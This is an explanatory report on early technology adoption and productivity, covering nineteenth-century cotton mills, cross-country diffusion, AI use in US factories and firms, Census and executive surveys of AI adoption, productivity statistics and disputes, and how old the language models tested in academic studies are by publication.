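The researchers compared cotton with papermaking and metalworking to check whether reorganisation was responsible. The latter two had also adopted new machinery, but they had organised their work in plants for centuries. Their productivity rose too, among the best and the worst plants alike. A larger share of their plants survived than in cotton, about 12% in papermaking and 38% in metalworking.

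Opening early put many of the mills at a disadvantage. In 1806, mills younger than the median age of three years were 58% more productive than older ones, and the gap was about the same after the researchers accounted for the type of machines, the number of workers and the amount of equipment per worker. Survivorship bias can't easily explain the gap, because the weakest older mills had had more time to close, which should have made the older group look more productive. By 1840, when mill design had matured, young mills no longer had an advantage.

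The buildings help explain why. Among 59 mills with surviving floor plans, those built before 1820 varied widely in shape and had up to seven floors. Later owners settled on about three floors, partly because of the risk of fire, and on a longer, narrower shape that suited the machines. Correcting a badly shaped building was expensive. Newcomers could learn from others' mistakes, and in 1806 mills near a highly productive one tended to be more productive too. That pattern had largely disappeared by 1840, as we would expect if good designs were common knowledge by then.

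Early adoption is much less dangerous when people can try a technology on a small scale and reverse the decision. A corn farmer could test a new seed on one field and change it the next year, but an investor in a cotton mill had to build the whole mill. A monthly AI subscription is more like the seed, while completely redesigning a company around one AI system is more like the mill.

### Countries that adopt late

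Differences in timing are much larger between countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. According to a working-paper abstract reproduced in Glenbrook's *Technology Adoption*, differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

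That figure comes from a model, not an experiment. Technology can make a country richer, but rich countries can also better afford railways and computers, and they tend to have the schools and institutions needed to use them. An estimate that ignored this would mistake some of the causes of adoption for its effects.

When a technology arrives may also matter less than how widely people use it afterwards. *If Technology Has Arrived* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they adopt new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. Differences in timing explained much of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity explained the divergence in the twentieth. *How do new technologies diffuse* (World Intellectual Property Organization) extended this work to 31 technologies and found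 that developing economies used them about half as intensively as advanced ones. A country could therefore get AI at the same time as everyone else and still gain much less from it.

### AI in American factories

McElheran and colleagues have some of the most detailed evidence on early adopters of AI. They helped the US Census Bureau write questions about AI for a 2021 survey of manufacturers and analysed about 28,500 plants. The questions covered technologies such as machine vision and uses such as predicting when equipment will fail. Nearly all of this was older, predictive AI, since ChatGPT did not yet exist. Only about 23% of American plants used any of it.

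The researchers combined the answers into an index of how heavily each plant used AI. They reported results for an increase of one standard deviation in the index, a common measure of how much plants differ. The main difficulty was selection, because well-run firms might both adopt AI sooner and perform better for other reasons. The researchers tried to address this in three ways.

#### Comparing similar plants

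Plants that used one standard deviation more AI had about 10% more value added (sales minus the cost of materials and other purchased inputs) when the researchers controlled only for the use of other data-analysis tools. This difference disappeared once they accounted for size, industry and a few other characteristics, because large plants produce more and also use more AI. After they also controlled for management practices, workers' education, equipment and age, they found that plants with more AI were 1.33% less productive.

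This comparison still leaves out anything the survey didn't measure. Plants that were less productive in 2019 tended to use slightly more AI in 2021, although the evidence for this was weak. Some may have adopted AI because they were already struggling, in which case AI did not cause all of their poor performance.

#### Using differences in AI expertise

The second method used an instrument, which is something that affects whether a plant uses AI but is otherwise unrelated to the plant's performance. The researchers used whether managers reported a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to adoption, reasoning that a good factory manager in 2021 might or might not know much about AI. By this method, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use reduced productivity by about 44%.

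That number applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample. These plants tended to store less of their information digitally than others, so they were probably poorly prepared for AI. The estimate is also fragile because it scales up a small difference in AI use. In the researchers' figures, plants that reported no shortage of expertise used only 0.083 standard deviations more AI and produced about 6% less per worker. If AI caused all of that difference in output, scaling up to a full standard deviation gives a loss of about 54%. If AI caused only half of it, the loss would be about 32%.

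McElheran and colleagues tested the method on plants that make one-off products and on firms with a single plant. In those groups, a lack of expertise made no clear difference to AI use or productivity. This supports the method because it suggests that expertise did not affect productivity except through AI use, though it doesn't prove the same for the remaining plants.

#### Following the same firms

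The third method compared each firm's productivity in 2012 and 2017 for about 55,000 firms, on the assumption that almost none used AI in 2012. Comparing each firm with itself removes the effect of permanent differences between firms, such as a good location or consistently good management. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with a fall of about 2% in productivity. Firms that concentrated on new products and markets lost less, and older firms lost more.

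All three methods found an early loss, so the evidence that there was a loss is stronger than the evidence for its size. In the 2021 survey, plants at least 25 years old accounted for most of the loss. Many had dropped practices that had worked well, such as reviewing production figures with front-line workers, and the researchers estimated that this explained about half of the older plants' loss. Plants that adopted AI also held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, which suggests that the disruption was real and not just the kind of accounting gap the productivity J-curve describes.

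#### The later gain

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. For each additional standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by about 0.8% more, revenue by 0.5% more and output per worker by 0.3% more. Younger firms did better, with about an extra 2% in output per worker. During the same period, employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%.

These figures include only firms still in the sample in 2021. If AI helped push some early adopters out of business, leaving them out makes the recovery look better than it was. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the later gain is weaker than for the early loss and is probably too favourable. The gain was also small. An extra 0.3% of output per worker over four years would not make up for a 2% loss, so the typical early adopter may still have been behind in 2021, although the two measures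 are not exactly the same.

### Experienced users of language models

Individuals can learn to use a chatbot much faster than a factory can reorganise, so any benefit from experience should appear sooner. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for this benefit in conversations from one week in February 2026. Its *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) says that people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and succeeded more often. The experienced group had used Claude for at least six months, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*.

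According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, experienced users' success rate was about five percentage points higher than newcomers'. The gap fell to three points when Anthropic accounted for the type of task, and was about four when it also accounted for the model, the country and the kind of use. The adjustment matters because newcomers were more likely to ask for haikus, sports scores or ideas for party food.

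A four-point gap is modest, and it may have causes other than learning. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) notes that Anthropic discusses two. People who signed up early may already have been more skilled with computers, which researchers call a cohort effect. People who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude, leaving a more successful group behind. If half of all new users succeeded 70% of the time, half succeeded 60% of the time, and nobody improved, the average would start at 65%. It would rise to about 67% if half of the less successful group left within six months.

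Anthropic also had Claude judge from the transcripts whether each conversation had achieved its goal. Experienced users may state their goals more clearly, which would make success easier to recognise without making the answer more useful. A stronger test would follow the same people from their first week, include those who stop using Claude, and have someone check the finished work.

Even real skills that early adopters learn may become less useful as models improve. Someone who learned in 2024 to break a problem into small steps for a chatbot may gain little from that habit with a 2026 model that plans the steps itself. Knowing how to spot a wrong answer in one's own field should stay valuable for longer.

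### Firms that adopted language models early

It is less clear whether companies that adopted language models early are now outperforming others. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reported in November that many companies had given their workers AI tools without working out what to do next. Brian Elliott, of the workplace consultancy Charter, said that individuals report being more productive but their companies see hardly any results. For example, AI has made it faster to write code, but not to decide what to do with it. Some banks are holding back because they worry about hacking or liability for an AI agent's mistakes.

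Peck also cites Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who concluded that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to large American companies outside technology. Revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat among S&P 500 companies, excluding seven technology giants.

Slok's figures average early and late adopters together, so they can't show whether the early ones did better. They also can't rule out a benefit to customers. If AI cuts every company's costs by 5% and competition cuts prices by the same proportion, margins stay flat. Revenue per worker can also stay flat while each worker produces more, because each unit sells for less. Cochrane's treadmill would predict this, but flat figures are equally consistent with AI having had no effect. Data on prices and the quantity of output would help distinguish the two explanations.

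### Separating early adoption from good management

Simply comparing early adopters with other firms can make early adoption look profitable even when it has no effect. Suppose AI does not affect growth, and an industry has equal numbers of well-run firms, which grow by 4% a year, and badly run ones, which grow by 1%. If 60% of the well-run firms adopt AI early and only 20% of the badly run ones do, three-quarters of the early adopters are well run. Early adopters will then grow by 3.25% a year on average and the rest by 2%.

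Researchers can detect this problem with records from before adoption. In the example, the early adopters would already have been growing faster before they bought any AI. Researchers need to know the year each firm adopted AI, its results for several years before that, and which firms later closed. McElheran and colleagues did not know the adoption years.

Evidence about early adoption is stronger when something other than good management decides who adopts first. During the Napoleonic Wars, a blockade kept British goods out of some parts of the French Empire more effectively than others, for reasons unrelated to the quality of local businesses. Juhász (2014), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that the better-protected regions expanded mechanised cotton spinning more. She also found that firms in regions with more spinning capacity after the wars were more productive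 30 years later (quoted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*). Most of the early mills had closed by then, so regions seem to have benefited from the early start even though it ruined many of the early adopters.

An experiment could test this for AI. Suppose a supplier has 400 similar firms on a waiting list and chooses 200 at random to start now and the rest to start in two years. The difference between the groups after two years would show the effect of using AI. The difference after five years, when both groups have had it for at least three, would show the effect of starting early. The second group should get whatever version is on sale when it starts, because a better and cheaper product is part of the benefit of waiting. The experiment would not measure the treadmill, since 400 firms are too few to lower prices across a large industry. To measure that, researchers would have to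 compare whole industries or regions that adopted AI at different times.

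## What adoption and productivity figures show about AI

Nobody has run an experiment on AI's effects across a whole economy, so most claims about those effects rest on business surveys and official statistics. Surveys produce results quickly, but most record only whether people use AI. Productivity figures come closer to measuring how useful AI is, but they are published later, are revised afterwards and mix the effects of AI with those of everything else.

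### The Census Bureau's business survey

The US Census Bureau runs the best-known survey of AI adoption, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau samples 1.2 million businesses, contacting 200,000 of them every two weeks and each business once every twelve weeks. About 20,000 replied to each round in late 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares several surveys.

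In September 2023 the Bureau began asking businesses whether, "in the last two weeks", they had used AI "in producing goods or services", with machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. At first 3.7% said yes, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues estimate in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024) that the share had risen to about 5% by February 2024.

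When The Economist wrote in August 2024 that AI was losing hype, it cited the share of firms that reported using AI, about 5%, as a sign of fading interest. The figure was accurate, but the survey question left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, as the Census Bureau explains in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A law firm whose staff used a chatbot every day for letters and marketing could therefore have correctly answered no. The share roughly doubled, to about 10%, by the autumn of 2025.

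On 17 November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover AI use "in any of its business functions". In the first survey with the new wording, 17.3% of businesses said yes, according to Kent Applied's tabulation, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Most of the increase must come from the wording, because the old measure had risen by only 3.9 percentage points in the year to September. Allen found that the change added 10.6 points in professional services, an increase of 47%. It added 7.5 points in manufacturing, but that was an increase of 159%, probably because many factories used AI in the office and few used it on the production line.

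Comparing the 5% from 2024 with a figure from 2026 therefore exaggerates the growth. Answers to the broader question alone still show a clear rise, from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026.

The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, after a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reproduces the new question, which includes a note that the technology was formerly called AI and new examples such as marketing, coding and customer service. The change seems to have made little difference to the share, which was 24.2% in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0% in the next. That second survey covered the two weeks to 1 November and was the latest in Kent Applied's table in late November.

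Few economic statistics appear as quickly as the results of the Census Bureau's business survey. *Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* (Boettcher, 2024) gives the delay as two weeks, and the answers about the two weeks ending on 4 October appeared on 22 October.

When figures are published quickly, it is easy to read too much into small changes. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census figures in which AI use among firms with at least 250 employees seemed to fall from about 14% to 12%. Firms of that size made up only 2.2% of respondents later that year, or about 440 in each survey. If 13% of 440 firms say yes, chance can easily move the result by three points either way. Averaging six surveys reduces this to about 1.3 points, but a two-point drop from a peak chosen afterwards is still weak evidence of a decline. Willison updated the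 chart in November 2026. On the broader question, use by these large firms had risen from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October.

A yes-or-no question also can't measure how much a firm uses AI. In a supplement to the survey, the Bureau asked about AI use in 15 business functions, such as marketing and human resources. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer. The share of firms using AI could therefore stop rising while existing users did far more with it, or keep rising even if most new users did very little.

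### Why surveys of workers give higher numbers

In November 2025, about 18% of American businesses said they used AI, while about 41% of workers said they used generative AI in their jobs. The figure for workers comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a survey of individuals.

Two very different adoption figures can both be right if one counts firms and the other counts employees. Suppose an economy has ten firms, nine with 10 employees each and one with 910. Only the large firm uses AI, and 40% of its staff use it. Then 10% of firms use AI, 91% of employees work for a firm that uses it, and about 36% of employees use it.

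The real American economy is lopsided in the same way. Allen reports that about 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms provide only 27% of jobs. The 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees provide 56% of jobs and are the most likely to use AI. Surveys that count workers therefore give large employers much more weight than surveys that count firms, which mostly measure small businesses.

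| Measure, late 2025 | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census business survey | Firms using AI in any function | 18% |
| Census business survey, weighted by employment | Workers whose employer uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers using generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose employer uses AI, according to senior executives | 78% |

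Firm size doesn't explain all the differences between the rows. The second and fourth both give the share of workers whose employer uses AI, yet one is more than twice the other. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty gave executives a list of technologies to choose from. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the list, which includes robotics and autonomous vehicles as well as text generation. Seeing "visual content creation" on a list may remind someone of a use that a general question about AI would not. Counting only large language models lowers the executives' figure from 78% to 54%.

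Allen suggests other reasons for the differences. About 10% of respondents to the Census survey said they did not know whether their business used AI. Some employees use chatbots without telling their managers. Senior executives may now feel pressure to say they are using AI, whereas in 2023 security worries may have made them more inclined to play it down.

Payment records avoid some of these problems but have others. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, about twice the Census figure. The data cover customers of Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, and these customers may be keener on new software than the average firm. The data also leave out free chatbot use and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

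Data on how often workers use generative AI are more useful for judging its economic effects than the share who use it at all. In the Real-Time Population Survey, about 35% of workers had used generative AI at least once in the previous week, but only 12% had used it every day. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to examine adoption by occupation and task, and described it as "widespread but shallow". Generative AI had reached many kinds of work, but within most of them fewer than half of workers used it. People doing nearly the same job were making different choices, so the nature of the work can't be the only thing limiting adoption.

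Surveys of individuals can also be slow. In June 2026, USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reported "new" Census data showing that 57% of American adults lived in a household where someone had recently used AI. The Census Bureau had collected the answers a year earlier, in June 2025, and released them in April 2026.

### How statisticians measure productivity

Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output divided by hours worked. In the third quarter of 2025, output at American businesses outside farming grew by 5.4% and hours worked by 0.5%, both at annual rates. Dividing 1.054 by 1.005 gives productivity growth of about 4.9%, the figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

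The 4.9% figure is an annualised rate, which is how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year. The actual increase over the three months was about 1.2%. Compared with the same quarter of 2024, productivity had risen by 1.9%. An article could accurately quote either 4.9% or 1.9%, and the two would leave very different impressions.

The Bureau usually publishes its first estimate about five weeks after a quarter ends and revises it about a month later, when it has better data on output and hours. The revisions can be large.

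| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

The first estimate of US nonfarm productivity growth for the third quarter of 2026, published on 5 November, was 3.6%. Forecasters had expected 2.8%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the increase over the previous year as 2.1%. On 8 December the Bureau raised the quarterly rate to 4.9%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026* (2026). That revision alone would add about 0.3 percentage points to the increase over the year. The estimate for manufacturing changed from a rise of 0.3% to a fall of 0.5%.

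Output per hour also rises when workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity corrects for this, but it needs data on capital and takes longer to calculate. The Bureau published its 2025 estimates for major industries in the *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* on 20 November 2026, almost eleven months after the year ended.

Even a final figure can't show why productivity changed. Average output can change just because the mix of workers does. Suppose five engineers each produce £100 of output an hour and five waiters each produce £30, for an average of £65. If three waiters lose their jobs, the average rises to £80, although nobody is working any better. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, attributes most of the sharp rise and fall in American productivity during the pandemic to changes in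 the mix of workers and in how intensively firms used their staff and equipment.

Productivity also changes with business conditions. Firms often keep experienced staff when sales fall, so output per hour drops and then recovers with demand. New companies, better management and investment in other technologies can raise productivity in the same year as AI. To attribute productivity growth in 2025 to AI, an economist would have to know how fast productivity would have grown without it.

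### The dispute over 2025

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who helped develop the productivity J-curve, argued in the Financial Times that AI's gains were becoming visible. He estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade. Ma (2026) explains in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that the argument relied partly on new employment figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy had kept growing at a healthy pace, which implied that output per worker was higher than previously thought.

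The jobs revision alone makes little difference. The United States has nearly 160 million payroll jobs, so 403,000 fewer by the end of the year would raise output per worker by about 0.25%. Most of the 2.7% therefore depended on output growth, and the fourth-quarter figure was still a provisional estimate.

The first official figure for the year was lower. CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* reports productivity growth of 2.2% in 2025, down from 3.0% in 2024. This casts some doubt on the claim that 2025 was the turning point, since productivity grew faster the year before, when fewer companies were using AI. It doesn't refute Brynjolfsson, who had said that several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm a trend.

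Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, took the opposite view the same week, writing that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". He saw no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. He said a J-curve might or might not explain the delay. He still held this view in October, when Moore (2026), in *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*, reported that only technology companies were benefiting so far.

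Slok's point about productivity is stronger than the one about margins, because competition can make companies pass savings on to customers instead of keeping them as profit. But the productivity point only counts against claims that AI has already had a large effect, since revisions to the data could easily obscure a small one.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve judged AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far. They completed most of their analysis in June and concluded that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They did find signs of AI's effect in the inflation figures, where Slok had seen none in February. Demand from data centres had pushed up the prices of memory chips and other goods enough to raise overall inflation. But this effect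 comes from building AI systems and doesn't show that the people using them have become more productive. Carollo and colleagues still think it likely that AI will eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity.

The timing of the recent acceleration in American productivity suggests that AI did not start it. Syverson, who developed the J-curve model with Brynjolfsson, calculates that productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and about 2.2% a year from mid-2022. The faster growth began before the release of ChatGPT, when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. It also coincided with a rise in new businesses and in people changing jobs. AI could still be contributing to the faster growth now.

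Comparing industries is a better test than the national total. If AI is responsible for faster productivity growth, growth should have accelerated most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson measured how each sector's contribution to productivity growth changed between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025, then compared that change with the sector's use of AI. The correlation was positive but too weak to rule out chance. It more than doubled when he left out retailing, which accelerated a lot while using little AI. Syverson acknowledges that this is risky, since dropping an inconvenient case can make almost any pattern look stronger. The second period also includes three years before ChatGPT existed.

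Stephen Brown, of the consultancy Capital Economics, sees clearer signs in information and communications technology, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. He thinks these industries cut jobs earlier because they had hired too many people during the pandemic, but that this no longer explains the cuts. Even if he is right, gains in industries whose workers make and understand software don't show that the rest of the economy is benefiting.

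The third-quarter figures for 2026 don't settle the dispute. A quarterly rate of 4.9% is what Brynjolfsson would hope to see, but productivity grew at a similar rate in the same quarter of 2025, and official growth for all of 2025 was 2.2%. Productivity rose 2.1% over the latest year, or perhaps 2.4% after the December revision, which is close to the average since mid-2022. So growth has remained faster than in the 2010s, but it has not clearly accelerated as more firms have adopted AI.

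### What executives report

Another way to look for AI's effects is to ask the people who run companies. Yotzov and colleagues combined surveys of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The US National Bureau of Economic Research published their working paper in February 2026. Most respondents were chief executives, finance directors or other senior managers, and 69% of the firms used some form of AI.

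Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in four countries how much AI had changed their own firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. The options were a large or small increase, a large or small decrease, or no effect, and 89% chose no effect. The first version of the paper reported "over 80%", so articles that quote different numbers may be describing the same study.

To calculate an average, the researchers counted each small change as 2.5% and each large one as 7.5%. The average gain was 0.29% over three years, about what would result if 9% of firms reported a small gain, 1% a large one and the rest none. In the United States it was 0.24%, or about 0.08 percentage points a year. That is roughly a ninth of the 0.7-point increase in annual productivity growth since the 2010s, which fits the Federal Reserve researchers' view that most of the increase has other causes.

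Executives can notice a large effect more easily than a small one. If AI raised a firm's sales per employee by 1% over three years while new customers, price changes and staff departures moved the figure by 10%, an executive might naturally answer "no effect". The survey is therefore good evidence against large gains at most firms by the end of 2025, but it can't distinguish a gain of zero from one of half a per cent.

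The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years, and those in the United States expected about 2.3%. A 2.3% gain would add roughly 0.75 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, about as much as the entire pickup since the 2010s. American employees expected a gain of only 0.9%.

Such forecasts aren't evidence of benefits. Executives in the American and British surveys have also forecast their own firms' sales. In one of these surveys, firms that forecast one percentage point more sales growth than others grew by about half a point more, so the forecasts were informative but exaggerated the differences between firms. Forecasting a new technology's effects is also harder than forecasting next year's sales.

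### From a faster task to a national figure

AI can save a lot of time on particular tasks and still change the national figures only slightly. Suppose it cuts the time that programmers, writers and analysts need for certain tasks by 30%. If these people work 20% of all hours in the economy and spend a quarter of their time on those tasks, the tasks account for 5% of all working hours (0.20 × 0.25). AI then saves 1.5% of all working hours (0.30 × 0.05).

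If all workers produce the same amount in 1.5% less time, output per hour rises by about 1.5%. Spread over five years, that gain adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimate of productivity growth for one quarter of 2026 by more than four times that amount.

If only half of the people doing these tasks use AI, the saving falls from 1.5% of hours to 0.75%. If those users spend half of the time saved on extra work and the rest on checking, improving quality or going home earlier, measured output per hour rises by about 0.4%. A doctor who finishes her notes sooner but sees the same number of patients in the same paid hours is better off, but her recorded productivity doesn't change.

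Survey data allow a rough estimate of how much time AI saves. American employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they used generative AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week, counting non-users as zero. If AI cut the time needed for all that work by 30%, the work would have taken about 2.6 hours without it. The average saving would then be nearly 0.8 hours, or about 1.9% of a 40-hour week. Executives reported a much smaller gain, perhaps because AI saves less than 30% on most tasks, because firms have not turned the saved time into sales, or because executives can't see gains of this size.

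Economists use similar arithmetic to make long-range forecasts but reach very different answers. Yotzov and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a 2023 estimate by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs that generative AI could raise labour productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade. The difference between the two measures is far too small to explain the gap.

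AI's effect on productivity depends heavily on how many tasks it affects. An extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise output per hour by about 16% over ten years. To produce that gain, AI would have to affect about 46% of all working hours if it saved 30% of the time on each task, or about 15% if it could do 90% of the work. The calculation covers only existing work done faster, so a new drug or material that AI helped to discover would add to the total.

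## Why published studies describe older AI models

How much AI adds to productivity depends on which tasks it can do well. Much of the evidence about which tasks those are comes from studies in which researchers tested a particular model on a particular task. More than a year often passes between the model's release and the study's publication, and by then the developer has usually released a newer model.

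### From release to publication

A hypothetical study of how well GPT-4o answers patients' questions might proceed as follows. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. A hospital team chooses it that autumn, writes a protocol and gets approval from an ethics committee. The team puts its questions to the model on 1 January 2025. Two doctors grade the answers, the team analyses the grades and writes a paper, and a journal receives it on 8 March, 299 days after the model's release. The team makes the changes reviewers ask for, and the article appears online on 23 July, 137 days after submission.

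Model age is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. It has two parts:

Model age at publication = model age at submission + delay after submission

In the example, the delay is 299 days before submission plus 137 days after it, or 436 days. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) reports these two medians for 545 journal articles with usable submission dates. A faster journal can shorten only the 137 days after submission. The earlier 299 days cover everything from choosing the model to writing the paper, and sometimes months at another journal that rejected it.

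The choice of model can affect the model's age at publication as much as the speed of the work does. OpenAI released a stronger model, o1, on 17 December 2024. If the hospital team had switched to it just before testing and kept the same timetable, the model would have been 218 days old at publication, half the age of the one the team used.

### How old the tested models are

Gabashvili collected 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that compared language models with each other or with a standard such as human performance. The median age of the newest model in each study was 474 days, or nearly 16 months, and the other models were often older.

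| Year of publication | Publications | Median model age | Published after a newer model's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 190 | 246 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 497 | 482 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 426 | 557 days | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 732 | 531 days | 97.0% |

The last column covers studies for which Gabashvili could identify a successor from the same developer. The figure in that column kept rising in 2026 even though the median age fell slightly.

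The figure for 2023 is low partly because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a study of it published the following year could not describe a very old model. Gabashvili also took nearly all the publications from 2023 and 2024 from existing reviews, but nearly all those from 2026 from her own searches. The overall median age is therefore more reliable than the trend. Kim and colleagues, whose work she cites, examined 5,343 medical papers and found a median model age of 14.2 months, the same as in the health-related studies in Gabashvili's collection.

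Peer review adds some delay, but most studies fall behind before it begins. Of the 494 journal articles with usable dates that appeared after a newer model's release, 398 (80.6%) had already been overtaken when the journal received them. When articles that were not overtaken are included, publishing every article on receipt would have cut the share overtaken from about 92% to 74%.

Preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review, had a median model age of 218 days, compared with 299 days for journal articles at submission. People who post preprints therefore seem to work faster or choose newer models. Gabashvili could not tell which, because she did not compare preprint and journal versions of the same papers. She also checked whether studies with human graders tested older models than studies with automatic grading. The difference was small enough to be due to chance,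 although she could classify the grading in fewer than half of the cases.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 papers and reports published between July 2025 and July 2026. The median model age was 281 days overall, 395 for journal articles and 56 for preprints. One journal article appeared three days after it was accepted, yet its newest model was already about 287 days old. In three preprints that appeared on the same day in July 2026, the newest models tested were also old, at 455 to 722 days.

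Iacono chose the 40 records by hand to cover many subjects, so his figures can't show what is typical. They are still useful for seeing how these researchers handled the delay. In 35 of the records, at least one tested model had a public successor by the time the work appeared. Only three research teams had clearly rerun any of their tests on a newer model.

### Distance from the frontier

A model's age in days doesn't show how far behind it is. Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet together, but Opus was considerably more capable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one score, Opus scores about 127 and Sonnet about 120. The scale fixes GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.

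Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used this index to compare the models in academic studies with the frontier model, the most capable AI model publicly available at a given date. They found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to early 2026 that evaluated language models. For 12,668 of these, they could calculate the gap between the paper's highest-scoring model and the frontier model at the time of testing.

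The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. About 17% of the papers tested the frontier model. The gap grew by about four points with each year of publication, and it grew in all five fields the researchers had planned to study.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence, because most authors don't report when they ran their tests. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave a date. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The assumption makes a large difference:

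| Assumed time from testing to publication | Median gap |
|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 points |
| 180 days | 10.45 points |
| 365 days | 3.83 points |

Among the 746 papers that stated a test date and had the necessary scores, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Perhaps researchers who record their test dates also take more care to use recent models. But the 180 days that Gringras and Salahshoor assumed between testing and publication may also be too short. Gabashvili found a median delay of 137 days after submission, which would leave 43 days for grading, analysis and writing in a typical journal article. If testing usually happens earlier than they assumed, fewer strong models existed at the time and the true gap is smaller.

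Another problem is that many authors write only "ChatGPT", which has run on a series of models. Gringras and Salahshoor counted an unspecified ChatGPT as a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. When they instead guessed the model from the date, the median gap fell to about nine points.

### Why 474 days and 10.45 points are different measures

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the frontier had risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model that was at the frontier on its release would be about 18 points behind after 474 days (14 × 474 ÷ 365), the median age of the models when the studies appeared.

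This figure is larger than 10.45 mainly because Gringras and Salahshoor measured up to the date of testing, while model age is measured up to publication. Many of the papers they reviewed also date from a period of slower progress, since the top score rose by only about four points between March 2023 and June 2024. However, their gap also includes models that were never at the frontier, such as the cheaper versions developers sell alongside their best ones, which makes it larger.

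The invented GPT-4o study shows how the gap changes along the way. GPT-4o scores 128.8 on the index.

| Date | Event | Best available score | GPT-4o's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Release | 128.8 | 0 |
| 1 January 2025 | Testing | 142.7 | 13.9 |
| 8 March 2025 | Submission | 142.7 | 13.9 |
| 23 July 2025 | Publication | 147.5 | 18.7 |

If the team had instead tested GPT-4o on 1 August 2024 and taken longer to write the paper, the gap at testing would have been 1.2 points, because the best model then was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. The gap at publication would still have been 18.7 points. If the paper left out the test date, the 180-day assumption would put the test in late January 2025, when the gap was 13.9 points, more than ten times the true figure.

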